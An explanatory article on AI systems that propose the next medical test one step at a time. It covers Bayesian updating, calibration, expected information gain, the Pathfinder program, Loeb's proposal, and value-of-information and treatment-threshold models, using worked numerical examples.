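# Step-by-step diagnosis with AI: how a system proposes the next medical test and a physician decides

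## What does it mean to diagnose one test at a time?

In sequential diagnosis, a physician chooses one test, looks at the result, and uses it to choose the next, instead of gathering every possible finding first and interpreting them all at the end. Most physicians work this way. They start from a complaint, list the diseases that might explain it (the differential diagnosis), and look for the question, examination or scan most likely to shorten the list. Since the 1960s, researchers have built computer programs that take part in this process, and many recent ones rely on language models.

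### The loop

A system that diagnoses one test at a time starts with what is already in the patient's record, such as age, complaint and history, and computes a probability for each class. A class is one of the diagnoses the system can tell apart or, in the simplest case, either "disease present" or "disease absent". The probability of a class is also called the system's confidence in it. The system then scores the tests that haven't been done yet and proposes the one with the highest score. The clinician can accept the proposal, order something else, or stop testing. If a test is done, the system adds the result to the record and recomputes the probabilities. This process repeats until the clinician stops testing or the system has no further test to propose.

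A case in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the later rounds of testing matter. The system, Decision2Care, worked through the hospital record of a patient who had abdominal pain shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, it put cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, at 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It put pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung and the correct diagnosis, at only 0.05. That figure rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. Across the study's 546 emergency admissions, the system ranked the correct disease first in 71.4% of runs on the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up.

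A conventional diagnostic classifier takes a fixed set of inputs, say twenty blood values and a scan, and returns one diagnosis instead of working in rounds. If a value is missing, the developers have to fill the gap with an estimate (imputation) or leave the patient out. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* that complete data are rare in practice and that imputation often introduces bias. A step-by-step system can treat a missing result as a test that someone could still order. But it then needs sensible probabilities for whatever subset of results is available, and twenty tests have more than a million possible subsets.

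*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) formalizes the process. The patient's state at step t is the initial history plus every result so far. Choosing a test from the available set produces a new result and therefore a new state. The process ends at a stopping time T, which varies from patient to patient. The system has to learn a policy, a rule that maps each state to a test or to a final diagnosis.

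In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual exam vignette presents the complaint, history, examination and test results all at once and asks for a diagnosis from a list. A high score doesn't show whether a model would settle on a diagnosis too early or order tests indiscriminately, because the vignette gives it no chance to do either. They therefore rebuilt 304 published cases so that each opens with only a few sentences. The model or physician then asks questions and orders tests, seeing only the findings they request, until they commit to a diagnosis.

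### Origins

*Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) describes an MIT program that diagnoses one test at a time. A doctor enters a single finding, such as a persistent cough. The program computes a probability for each disease from stored figures on how often each disease produces each finding. It then weighs the cost of every relevant test against the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis and requests a test, such as a chest X-ray. The doctor enters the result and the program repeats the calculation, until no remaining test is worth its cost. The doctor can overrule a request, in which case the program can fall back on its second-best option. The doctor can also name a suspected disease and get the best test for confirming or refuting it.

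Gorry contrasted this with an earlier program for congenital heart disease by Homer Warner and his associates, which used the same kind of probability calculation but only after someone had collected all the relevant findings. Gorry also tried the sequential program on heart disease and on bone tumours, where it chose from thirty-two tests to distinguish nine tumour types. Gorry concluded that working in sequence can substantially reduce the number of tests. The published bone tumour results cover only twelve real cases, though Gorry described them as typical of a larger study.

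The method reached medical readers the next year through Gorry and Barnett's (1968) *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, published in the journal of the American Medical Association. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, credits them with bringing to computers a cycle that diagnosticians already followed. Heckerman's program, Pathfinder, helped pathologists distinguish more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes under the microscope. The pathologist could enter any feature or ask which one to look at next. In the book's worked example, the pathologist enters three features and then asks for advice. Entering the recommended fourth feature leaves only one disease on the list, the early phase of AIDS.

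### Two tests and Bayes' rule

How much a test result should change the probability of disease depends on how often the test misses the disease in people who have it and how often it reports the disease in people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The probability of disease is called the pre-test probability before the result and the post-test probability after it.

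Suppose a patient's symptoms and history give a 30% probability of some disease, and two tests are available. Test A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so it misses few sick people but gives many false positives. Test B has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, so it misses more sick people but rarely gives a false positive.

Now imagine 1,000 such patients, 300 with the disease and 700 without. Test A comes back positive for 270 of the 300 and, wrongly, for 210 of the 700. That makes 480 positive results, and 270 of them, or 56%, belong to people who have the disease. Among the 520 negative results there are 30 people with the disease, or 5.8%. Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula:

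post-test probability (positive result) = (pre-test × sensitivity) ÷ [pre-test × sensitivity + (1 − pre-test) × (1 − specificity)]

For test A this gives 0.27 ÷ 0.48 = 56%, and for test B 0.21 ÷ 0.245 = 86%. For a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) replaces sensitivity and specificity replaces (1 − specificity). Test A then gives 0.03 ÷ 0.52 = 5.8%, and test B gives 0.09 ÷ 0.755 = 11.9%.

A shorter method, better suited to repeated updates, uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a test result in someone with the disease divided by its probability in someone without it. For a positive result this is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and for a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of disease unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the result changes that probability. To apply the ratio, one converts the probability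 of disease to odds (30% is 3 to 7, or 0.43), multiplies by the ratio, and converts the new odds back to a probability.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio, positive | Likelihood ratio, negative | Probability after positive | Probability after negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 3 | 0.14 | 56% | 5.8% |
| B | 70% | 95% | 14 | 0.32 | 86% | 11.9% |

Neither test is better in every respect. A positive result on B is much more informative than a positive result on A, but a negative result on A is more reassuring than a negative result on B.

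If the clinician orders B and it comes back positive, the odds rise from 0.43 to 6, which is the 86% probability in the table. That becomes the pre-test probability for the next test. If A is then also positive, the odds rise to 18 and the probability to 94.7%. If A is negative instead, the odds fall to 0.86 and the probability to 46%, which leaves the diagnosis uncertain again. The order of the tests doesn't change the final probability once both results are in, but it does affect how many tests the patient has, because the first result may make the second test unnecessary.

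Stopping early risks missing the disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes serial testing, where the first result decides whether a second test is done, from parallel testing, where everyone has every test. In serial testing, a patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second, however accurate the second is. If the clinician runs A first and stops whenever it is negative, 520 of the 1,000 patients avoid test B, but 30 of those 520 have the disease.

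The 94.7% also assumes that the two tests err independently. Among people without the disease, a false alarm on B must not make a false alarm on A any more likely, and the same must hold for misses among people with the disease. Fanshawe and colleagues call this a strong assumption. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, it is reasonable only when the tests have different biological bases, as when one looks for visible damage in tissue and the other for genetic material. Two scans on which the same harmless scar can look like disease would not meet this condition. Suppose that A gives a false alarm in 60% of the healthy people whom B has already wrongly flagged, instead of the usual 30%, while its sensitivity stays at 90%. The likelihood ratio of a positive A after a positive B is then 1.5 rather than 3, and the probability of disease after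 both positives is 90%, not 94.7%. A system that multiplied the usual ratios would overstate the evidence for disease, and the error would grow as it added more related tests.

### Confidence and calibration

A system's stated probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated system gives an 80% probability of a disease, about 80% should turn out to have it. Checking calibration therefore takes many cases, and one wrong diagnosis proves little. The 0.89 for cholecystitis in the patient without a gallbladder looks absurd to a physician, but even a perfectly calibrated system would be wrong in about 11 of every 100 cases to which it gave that probability.

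Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to give sick patients higher probabilities than healthy ones. Halving every probability would make the numbers wrong without changing how patients are ranked. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had compared in 2 million patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With 20% as the cut-off for intervention, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. In a diagnostic loop, poor calibration could do more harm, because the probabilities affect the choice of the next test and the decision to stop testing as well as the decision to treat.

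A system can also lose its calibration when it is used in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer. In the two-test example, suppose developers at a specialist hospital build the 30% starting point into a system, and a general clinic then adopts it, although only 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease. After a positive test B, the system will still report an 86% chance of disease, but the correct figure is 61%, even if the test performs exactly as before.

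Most work on calibration holds the evidence for each question fixed, but in stepwise diagnosis the evidence grows with every round. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) introduces the term "evidence-state calibration" for the stricter requirement that a system's confidence match its chance of being right at each state of the evidence. A system might be well calibrated after a full work-up but far too confident when it has only the patient's history, which is when it has to decide whether another test is worthwhile.

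Current models do not consistently meet even the ordinary standard. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Jev, the model that supplies Decision2Care's probabilities, answered 172 examination questions with an average confidence within 1.5 percentage points of its accuracy. One competitor was overconfident by about 7 points and another underconfident by 5 to 6. But *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested models on three other sets of medical questions, and every model was overconfident on every set, Jev by 6 to 14 points. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an answer a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the answer was correct only 41.1% of the time. So good calibration on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on another, let alone on real patients. Bao and colleagues used Decision2Care's confidence only to rank cases from more to less certain, and write that its calibration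 would still need checking in the population where a hospital meant to use it.

### Who places the order

Systems that run the same loop can differ in how much they do without a person, and we can distinguish three degrees of autonomy.

Some systems only suggest tests. ACTMED, built by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, suggests the test it predicts will be most informative. It goes no further until the clinician reviews the suggestion, carries out the test and enters the result.

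A system may instead fill in the order for a test and wait for a clinician to confirm it. The clinician still decides, but agreeing takes much less effort than choosing something else.

A system may also place orders by itself. In its evaluation, Decision2Care did this without a clinician, using a fixed rule to order any test whose probability of being needed reached 0.5. These orders only retrieved findings that a hospital had already recorded, so a needless scan cost nothing and exposed nobody to radiation. For clinical use, Bao and colleagues intend a clinician to approve, modify or reject each proposed order. They leave it to prospective studies to show how clinicians would actually use the system.

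## How does a system work out which test would tell it most?

Neither test A nor test B from the earlier example is better in every respect, and a system has to choose between them before it has either result. It therefore needs one score for each test that takes into account every result the test might give. A standard choice is expected information gain, which is how much the system predicts a test will reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, on average.

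### Entropy and expected information gain

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. One multiplies the probability of each class by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds the products and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p(class) × log₂ p(class)

Entropy is measured in bits. With two possible diagnoses, it is 0 when the diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. It can be higher with more possible diagnoses, and sixty equally likely ones give an entropy of 5.9 bits. For the patient in the example, who has a 30% chance of disease, entropy starts at 0.88 bits.

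To score test A, the system first lists the possible results, here positive and negative. It then works out how likely each one is, which the earlier count of 1,000 patients put at 48% and 52%. Next it applies Bayes' rule to each result as if that result had already arrived, and computes the entropy that would remain. Finally it averages the two remaining entropies, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtracts the average from the starting entropy:

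expected information gain = H(now) − Σ p(result) × H(after that result)

| Test | Result | Probability of result | Probability of disease afterwards | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 48% | 56% | 0.99 |
| A | Negative | 52% | 5.8% | 0.32 |
| B | Positive | 24.5% | 86% | 0.59 |
| B | Negative | 75.5% | 11.9% | 0.53 |

Test A would leave an average entropy of 0.64 bits, for a gain of about 0.24. Test B would leave 0.54 bits, for a gain of about 0.34, so the system proposes B.

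A positive result on A would leave the system less certain, because it moves the probability from 30% to 56%, which is closer to 50%. A single result can increase uncertainty in this way, but the average uncertainty over all possible results of a test can't be higher than before the test, as long as the system's probabilities obey Bayes' rule.

The ranking also depends on the patient's current probability of disease. If it were already 95%, A would score slightly higher, at 0.068 bits against 0.066. At that point only a convincing negative result could change the probability much, and A's negative results are more convincing. A system therefore has to score the tests again after every result.

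### Measuring the change in belief

Some systems score a test by how far its result would move the probabilities, instead of by how much uncertainty would remain. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the probabilities before the result (the prior) to those after it (the posterior):

D = Σ p(class after) × log₂ [p(class after) ÷ p(class before)]

The divergence is zero if the result changes nothing and positive otherwise. The two measures can differ for a single result. A positive result on test A raises entropy by 0.11 bits, yet its divergence is 0.21 bits because the probabilities have changed a lot. A negative result on A has a divergence of 0.27 bits. The average divergence, weighted by the probabilities of the two results, is 0.24 bits, exactly the expected information gain of A.

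This is no coincidence. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the expected divergence splits into two sums:

Σ p(r) Σ p(c|r) log₂ p(c|r) − Σ [Σ p(r) p(c|r)] log₂ p(c)

Here r runs over the results and c over the classes, and p(c|r) is the probability of a class after a result. The first sum is the negative of the average remaining entropy. The bracket in the second sum is the average posterior for class c. If that average equals the prior p(c), the second term, including its minus sign, is the starting entropy, and the whole expression is the expected information gain. Test A meets this condition because 48% of 56.25% plus 52% of 5.77% is 30%, the prior.

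A program meets the condition automatically if it applies Bayes' rule to one fixed set of probabilities, but it may not if it asks a language model for each probability separately. For example, a program of the second kind might put a disease at 30% and predict that a test will move it to 70% or to 20%, with equal chances. The average of the two is 45% rather than 30%, so the estimates are inconsistent. The drop in entropy is then only 0.08 bits, but the expected divergence is 0.26 bits. Most of the higher score comes from the inconsistency, not from the test. The choice between the two formulas can therefore change which test ranks first in systems such as ACTMED, which rely on a language model's estimates.

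### One test ahead or several

Both scores treat the next test as if it were the last. Computer scientists call this one-step, greedy or myopic selection. It can fail when tests are informative only in combination.

In a hypothetical example, half the patients are sick, and a hormone is high half the time and low half the time in sick and healthy people alike. The morning and evening readings always match in healthy people and always differ in sick people. Either reading alone leaves the probability of disease at 50%, so each has an expected information gain of zero. Together they settle the diagnosis, a gain of one bit. A one-step system that applies any penalty for ordering a test would order neither reading and leave the probability at 50%.

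A system that scored pairs of tests would find the answer, but looking ahead takes much more computation. With twenty tests, each positive or negative, one-step selection requires 20 scores. Looking two tests ahead means scoring the other 19 tests after each of the 40 possible first results, or 760 scores, and looking three ahead means 27,360. A complete plan must also specify when to stop and what to do after every combination of results. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, put the number of such plans at more than 2ⁿ for n remaining tests and call searching all of them unfeasible. Their program, Pathfinder, used the one-step method, which they credit to Gorry and Barnett.

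Gorry and Barnett found that the shortcut caused no significant loss of accuracy in their program for congenital heart disease. Heckerman and colleagues had made no such comparison for Pathfinder and report only that the program's questions almost always impressed their expert. They also warn that the shortcut could lead the pathologist to stop too soon, because two features might each be too uninformative to justify their cost even when the pair is well worth observing.

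Greedy choice, which means picking the best single test at each step, has a mathematical guarantee if the measure of usefulness meets two conditions. The first is that another test is never expected to reduce the total usefulness. The second, called adaptive submodularity, is a form of diminishing returns in which the expected contribution of any given test never grows as other results come in. Golovin and Krause (2011) proved in *Adaptive Submodularity* that when both conditions hold, choosing k tests greedily achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the usefulness of the best possible plan of k tests.

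Expected information gain doesn't satisfy the second condition in general. In the hormone example, the evening reading has an expected gain of zero before the morning reading and one bit after it. Even tests that err independently can violate the condition. For a disease with a 1% probability, test A has an expected gain of about 0.01 bits. If another result raises the probability to 50%, A's expected gain rises to 0.30 bits.

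Other measures do qualify, including one that Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) proposed in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. It considers pairs of possible cases with different diagnoses and counts the pairs in which a test would rule out at least one case, weighted by their probabilities. The hormone example has four equally likely cases (high-high, low-low, high-low and low-high) and four pairs that join a healthy case to a sick one. The morning reading eliminates three of those pairs whether it is high or low. By this measure the reading is clearly worth taking, although it doesn't change the probability of disease.

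### Pathfinder

Pathfinder was a large working system that made these calculations. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983 to help general pathologists read lymph nodes, which are hard to interpret. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists changed up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

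The program covered 25 benign diseases, 9 Hodgkin's lymphomas, 18 non-Hodgkin's lymphomas and 10 cancers that had spread from elsewhere. It treated them as mutually exclusive, since two diseases in one patient almost always affect different nodes or different parts of a node. Its "tests" were mostly features that a pathologist can see under the microscope, over 100 of them, along with some clinical and laboratory findings. Each feature had a fixed set of possible values. Necrosis (dead tissue), for example, could be absent, present or prominent.

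The first version followed a fixed path through a set of rules. Its expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, was frustrated that many of its questions were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. Later versions computed a probability for every disease and used those probabilities to choose which features to suggest. Nathwani supplied the underlying figures from experience, because collecting data for thousands of probabilities, some as small as one in a million, would have taken far too long.

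In preliminary tests of the second version, Heckerman found that it misdiagnosed more than 10% of cases because Nathwani had given a probability of zero to findings that were merely unlikely. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a single zero rules out a disease permanently, however strongly later findings point to it. Nathwani then reassessed all the probabilities, paying more attention to rare events.

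Pathfinder ranked features by their expected benefit to the patient rather than in bits, because entropy treats every confusion between diseases as equally bad. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease means a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, whereas mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis is often fatal. The program went through the possible values of each unobserved feature and estimated how much better off the patient would be, on average, if the diagnosis took that feature into account. This benefit is the feature's value of information. The program subtracted a penalty for the money, delay and tedium of making the observation, then listed the features with the highest net scores. If no feature scored above zero, it advised the pathologist to stop and make a diagnosis.

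Heckerman and colleagues informally checked how much such a ranking depends on whose preferences go into it. They replaced their detailed model of patient preferences with a crude one, in which the only mistake that mattered was confusing a benign disease with a malignant one. The suggested features often stayed much the same, but the suggested diagnoses were more sensitive to changes in preferences. The researchers therefore allowed Pathfinder to recommend features but not a diagnosis, and had it report the probabilities instead.

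The system showed suggestions only on request, several at a time, and the pathologist could ignore them and enter something else. To see the reason for a suggestion, the pathologist could open a chart of how strongly each possible finding would favour one of the two leading diseases over the other. In the consultation that ended with a diagnosis of early AIDS, the recommended fourth feature was monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The chart showed that finding them would favour early AIDS over a benign overgrowth of the node by a factor of more than 100, and that their absence would favour the benign condition by a factor of almost 10. It also showed that looking for them would cost almost nothing.

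The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a commercial version, Intellipath, in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Pathfinder's early probabilistic versions wrongly assumed that, within any one disease, each feature was independent of all the others. In certain diseases, for instance, a node packed with follicles (round clusters of immune cells) is much more likely to have its sinuses, the channels between them, partly or completely destroyed. Because these two findings are close to a single fact, a program that multiplies in a likelihood ratio for each will count that fact twice.

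In the extreme case, a laboratory runs test B twice on the same blood sample, and any error in the first run recurs in the second, so the two results always match. After one positive, the probability of disease is 86%, and a second positive doesn't change it. But a program that assumes the results are independent multiplies the odds by 14 again, from 6 to 84, and reports 98.8%.

The assumption also distorts the choice of test. After the first positive on B, such a program would calculate an expected information gain of 0.170 bits for repeating B and 0.165 bits for A, so it would recommend the worthless repeat over a test that could change the diagnosis. To choose correctly, a system needs the probability of each result given both the disease and the earlier results. Calculated that way, the expected gain from repeating B is zero.

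Dependent findings are sometimes more informative together than separately, and a program that ignores the dependence can end up less certain than it should be. In the hormone example, a program that assumed independence would stay at 50% even with both readings, because all the information lies in whether they match. A related problem arose in Pathfinder with necrotizing lymphadenitis, a disease with two subtypes. One subtype always shows necrosis, and the other never shows large numbers of plasma cells, a type of immune cell. A node with many plasma cells and no necrosis therefore can't have either subtype. A program that combined the subtypes and treated the two features as independent would still list the disease as possible, since each finding on its own is compatible with it. The developers solved this by treating the subtypes as separate diseases.

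For the other dependencies they built a belief network, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the probabilities of the second may depend on the first. According to Heckerman, the network needed 74,854 probabilities, while the version that assumed independence needed 16,620. Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 of the 74,854, because he could group diseases for which a feature had the same probabilities and give one set for the whole group. The network also slowed the program. It usually updated in under a second, but took almost 20 minutes for some features in the largest cluster of related ones.

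Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested whether the extra work was worthwhile. For 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, a less specialized pathologist examined the slides and entered the features into both versions. Nathwani then rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them. The network averaged 8.94 and the independence version 7.99, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

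They then looked at the 15 cases in which the ratings differed most. The network had done better in 12 of them, and its handling of dependence had helped in 8 of those 12. In only 3 of those 8 cases, the pathologist had entered features that depended on each other. In the other 5, the benefit was indirect, because Nathwani had given better probabilities when he could first specify the type of cell and then estimate its colour, instead of averaging over all the types in his head. So part of the network's apparent gain from correcting double counting came from the expert's better estimates.

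A second comparison measured the harm to a patient from acting on the program's probabilities instead of Nathwani's own. The average loss was 340 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) for the independence version and 16 for the network. All of this harm came from the few cases in which the program's probabilities led to a different diagnosis from Nathwani's, six of 53 for the independence version and three for the network. The statistical evidence for the difference was also weaker (p = 0.08).

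The study shows that the network reproduced Nathwani's reasoning well, but it does not support Heckerman and Nathwani's conclusion that the network was at least as accurate as its expert. Nathwani had supplied the program's probabilities, and its results were compared with his own judgement of the listed features, not with the disease the patient turned out to have. The researchers chose this design because, in a separate study that used the true diagnosis, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognizing features were large enough to hide any difference between the two versions. For a pathologist at the microscope, seeing the features correctly may therefore have mattered more than how the program combined them.

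The experiment also did not test Pathfinder's choice of features. The pathologist could consult the suggestions when unsure what to enter next, and she usually stopped when both versions had run out of suggestions. But in several cases she ignored the remaining suggestions because she thought they would make little difference, and in several others she added features that neither version had suggested. Nobody compared her sequence of observations with one that followed the program's ranking, or counted how many observations the ranking saved.

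### Loeb's proposal

Pathfinder depended on one expert's estimates for one organ. *A new approach to medical diagnostic decision support* (Loeb, 2021) proposes drawing the figures from electronic health records and covering all of medicine, or roughly 5,000 tests and 14,000 diagnoses. Loeb's "Bayesian exploration" starts with the diagnoses that are still possible and finds the test that would best separate them, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference goes from results to diagnoses. The method came from robotics, where Loeb and a graduate student had used it to let a robot identify 117 objects by touch with 95% accuracy.

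The method begins with a calculation that a computer can do in advance. For each test and each pair of diagnoses, the computer measures how much the results of patients who had one diagnosis overlap with those of patients who had the other, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient. If the test has discrete results, the computer multiplies the probabilities of each result under the two diagnoses, takes the square root of the product, and adds up the roots. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions of results are identical and 0 if they have no results in common. This gives each test a table of overlaps for every pair of diagnoses.

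When a patient arrives, the system takes each test's entries in the table, weights them by the current probabilities of the diagnoses involved, and adds them up. The total represents the confusion likely to remain after the test, so the test with the lowest total is the most useful. Perfectly separating two diseases the patient almost certainly doesn't have does little to lower a test's total.

For the two tests in the running example, the overlap is 0.78 for A and 0.72 for B, so this method also proposes B. With only two classes, the current probabilities change every test's total by the same factor, so Loeb's score would rank B first at any starting probability. Expected information gain instead ranks A first when disease is already very likely. The difference between the tests is tiny at that point, and with many diagnoses the current probabilities do affect Loeb's ranking.

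The system then divides each test's benefit by its cost, which includes the charge, the risk of complications and the harm from waiting for the result. Loeb would also include the cost of follow-up tests in each test's score, so here the design does look more than one test ahead. In Loeb's example, three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The first test can pick out the third diagnosis but usually can't tell the other two apart, so half the time the patient will also need the second test. If the second test settles every case by itself and costs are the same for every patient, starting with the first test is cheaper on average only if it costs less than half as much as the second.

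The clinician would see two lists side by side, with diagnoses ranked by probability and tests ranked by benefit per unit of cost. They could click any item to select it, or ignore the advice. Selecting a test would also place a coded order. Loeb hopes this would improve the records, because clinicians would need to type less free text.

Gorry and Barnett's program and Pathfinder ranked tests by benefit and cost decades before the approach covered in Medical Xpress' *New AI model learns from thousands of possibilities to suggest medical diagnoses* (2021). In that article, Loeb says of the approach, "This hasn't been done before," which is true of the overlap measure and the proposed scale but not of the basic idea.

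The proposal also leaves the problem of dependence unsolved, as Pathfinder's early versions did. The system computes each table of overlaps for one test at a time, so a test that duplicates the last one would keep its good score as long as the same diagnoses remained under consideration. The proposal is still a design, and Loeb reports no trial of it on patients or past records. To build the tables, developers would need records with a correct final diagnosis for each patient. Loeb acknowledges that this is a particular problem for rare diseases, where the answer often emerges only at another hospital or at autopsy.

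## When is another test worth doing?

Expected information gain measures how much a test is expected to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, but it doesn't account for what the physician would do with the result. A test can make a diagnosis much more certain without changing the treatment. To judge whether a test is worth doing, one has to compare how the patient would fare with and without it.

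### A more informative test with no value

Suppose the physician must decide whether to treat the earlier patient, who has a 30% chance of disease. Treating a sick patient gives 9 units of health benefit, treating a healthy one does 1 unit of harm through side effects, and giving no treatment counts as 0. If p is the probability of disease, the average benefit of treatment is 9p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 10%, the treatment threshold. The patient is well above it, so a physician with no tests available should treat.

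For 1,000 such patients, treating everyone yields 300 × 9 − 700 × 1 = 2,000 units, or 2.00 per patient. If the physician orders test A and treats only those who test positive, 270 sick and 210 healthy patients get the treatment. Thirty sick patients go untreated, but 490 healthy patients avoid the side effects, and the yield rises to 2.22 units per patient. The difference of 0.22 units per patient is test A's value of information.

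The probability of disease would be 86% after a positive result on test B and 11.9% after a negative one. Both figures are above the 10% treatment threshold, so the physician should treat either way, and the average stays at 2.0. Test B therefore has zero value, even though it has the higher expected information gain. Withholding treatment after a negative result would lower the average to 1.86.

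In general:

value of information = Σ p(result) × (benefit of the best action after that result) − (benefit of the best action now)

Leaving aside the test's cost, risks and delay, the expected value of a test is never negative, because the physician can always ignore the result. It is zero if the same action is best after every possible result.

Test B can still be useful after a negative A. The probability of disease is then 5.8% and the physician would not treat, but a positive B would raise it to 46% and change that decision. Among the 520 patients with a negative A, B would find 21 of the 30 who are sick and wrongly flag about 25 who are healthy. The average over all 1,000 patients would rise from 2.22 to 2.38.

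### Testing and treatment thresholds

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned this reasoning into a rule with two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the physician should treat without testing. Between the two, the physician should test and act on the result.

Both cut-offs follow from comparing three options. Let b be the benefit of treating a sick patient and h the harm of treating a healthy one:

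- No treatment is worth 0.
- Treating everyone is worth p × b − (1 − p) × h.
- Testing and treating the positives is worth p × sensitivity × b − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × h.

Testing is as good as no treatment when

p = (1 − specificity) × h ÷ [(1 − specificity) × h + sensitivity × b]

which is the testing threshold. At this probability, a positive result brings the patient exactly to the treatment threshold. Testing is as good as treating everyone when

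p = specificity × h ÷ [specificity × h + (1 − sensitivity) × b]

which is the test-treatment threshold. Here a negative result brings the patient down exactly to the treatment threshold.

| Test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold | Value at 5% | Value at 10% | Value at 30% | Value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6% | 44% | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B | 0.8% | 26% | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |

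Each test is worth most at a 10% risk of disease, where treating and not treating would otherwise be equally good choices. Test B is better for patients at low risk because its positive results are stronger evidence of disease.

These ranges hold only if the test is free and harmless, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. If test A cost 0.1 units, its range would shrink from 3.6–44% to 4.8–37.5%.

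Finding the right values for benefit and harm is the harder problem. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, the treatment threshold calculated from expected benefits and harms was about 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20–50%. One possible reason is that physicians find it worse to harm a patient through treatment than to let the disease cause harm. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that the participants gave by intuition.

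The threshold also depends on how ill the patient is. Another study asked clinicians about hypothetical hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their answers implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for stable patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. Testing with Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid genetic test, made sense when the probability of tuberculosis was 8.2–97% for stable patients and 0.08–23% for unstable ones. At a probability of 50%, then, a stable patient should be tested and an unstable one treated at once.

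In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues object that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences. They also argue that the model often fails for conditions defined partly by their health outcomes.

### Adding the cost of the test

A test costs money and can cause pain, delay treatment or injure the patient. *Implications on Feature Detection when using the Benefit-Cost Ratio* (2020) describes two main ways to combine benefit and cost. One is to divide the benefit by the cost, as in Loeb's design. The other is to weight the two and subtract the cost, as in Pathfinder.

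Subtracting a test's cost from its value can rank tests differently from dividing its value by its cost. Suppose that test A has a value of 0.22 units and costs 0.05, and that a urine dipstick has a value of 0.03 and costs 0.005. Test A ranks higher by subtraction, with a net benefit of 0.17 against 0.025, but the dipstick ranks higher by division, with a ratio of 6 against 4.4.

Subtraction gives the right answer for a single patient who will have only one of the tests, since test A leaves that patient better off. Division makes sense for a clinic with a fixed budget and more patients than it can test. With 10 units to spend, the clinic could give test A to 200 patients, for a total benefit of 44 units, or the dipstick to 2,000 patients, for a benefit of 60 units.

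Dividing benefit by cost is also convenient when the benefit is in bits and the cost is in dollars, because nobody has to decide how many dollars a bit is worth. But the ratio then gives no natural stopping point, since every test that provides any information has a positive score. *Value of Information Lattice* (2014) makes a related criticism of EG2, a 1991 method that picks the measurement with the lowest ratio of cost to discriminating power. EG2 takes measurement costs into account but does not directly balance them against the cost of a wrong classification.

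### When to stop

A common rule is to stop testing when confidence reaches a fixed level. The system in *The Curious Language Model* (2025), for example, answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise takes the step with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

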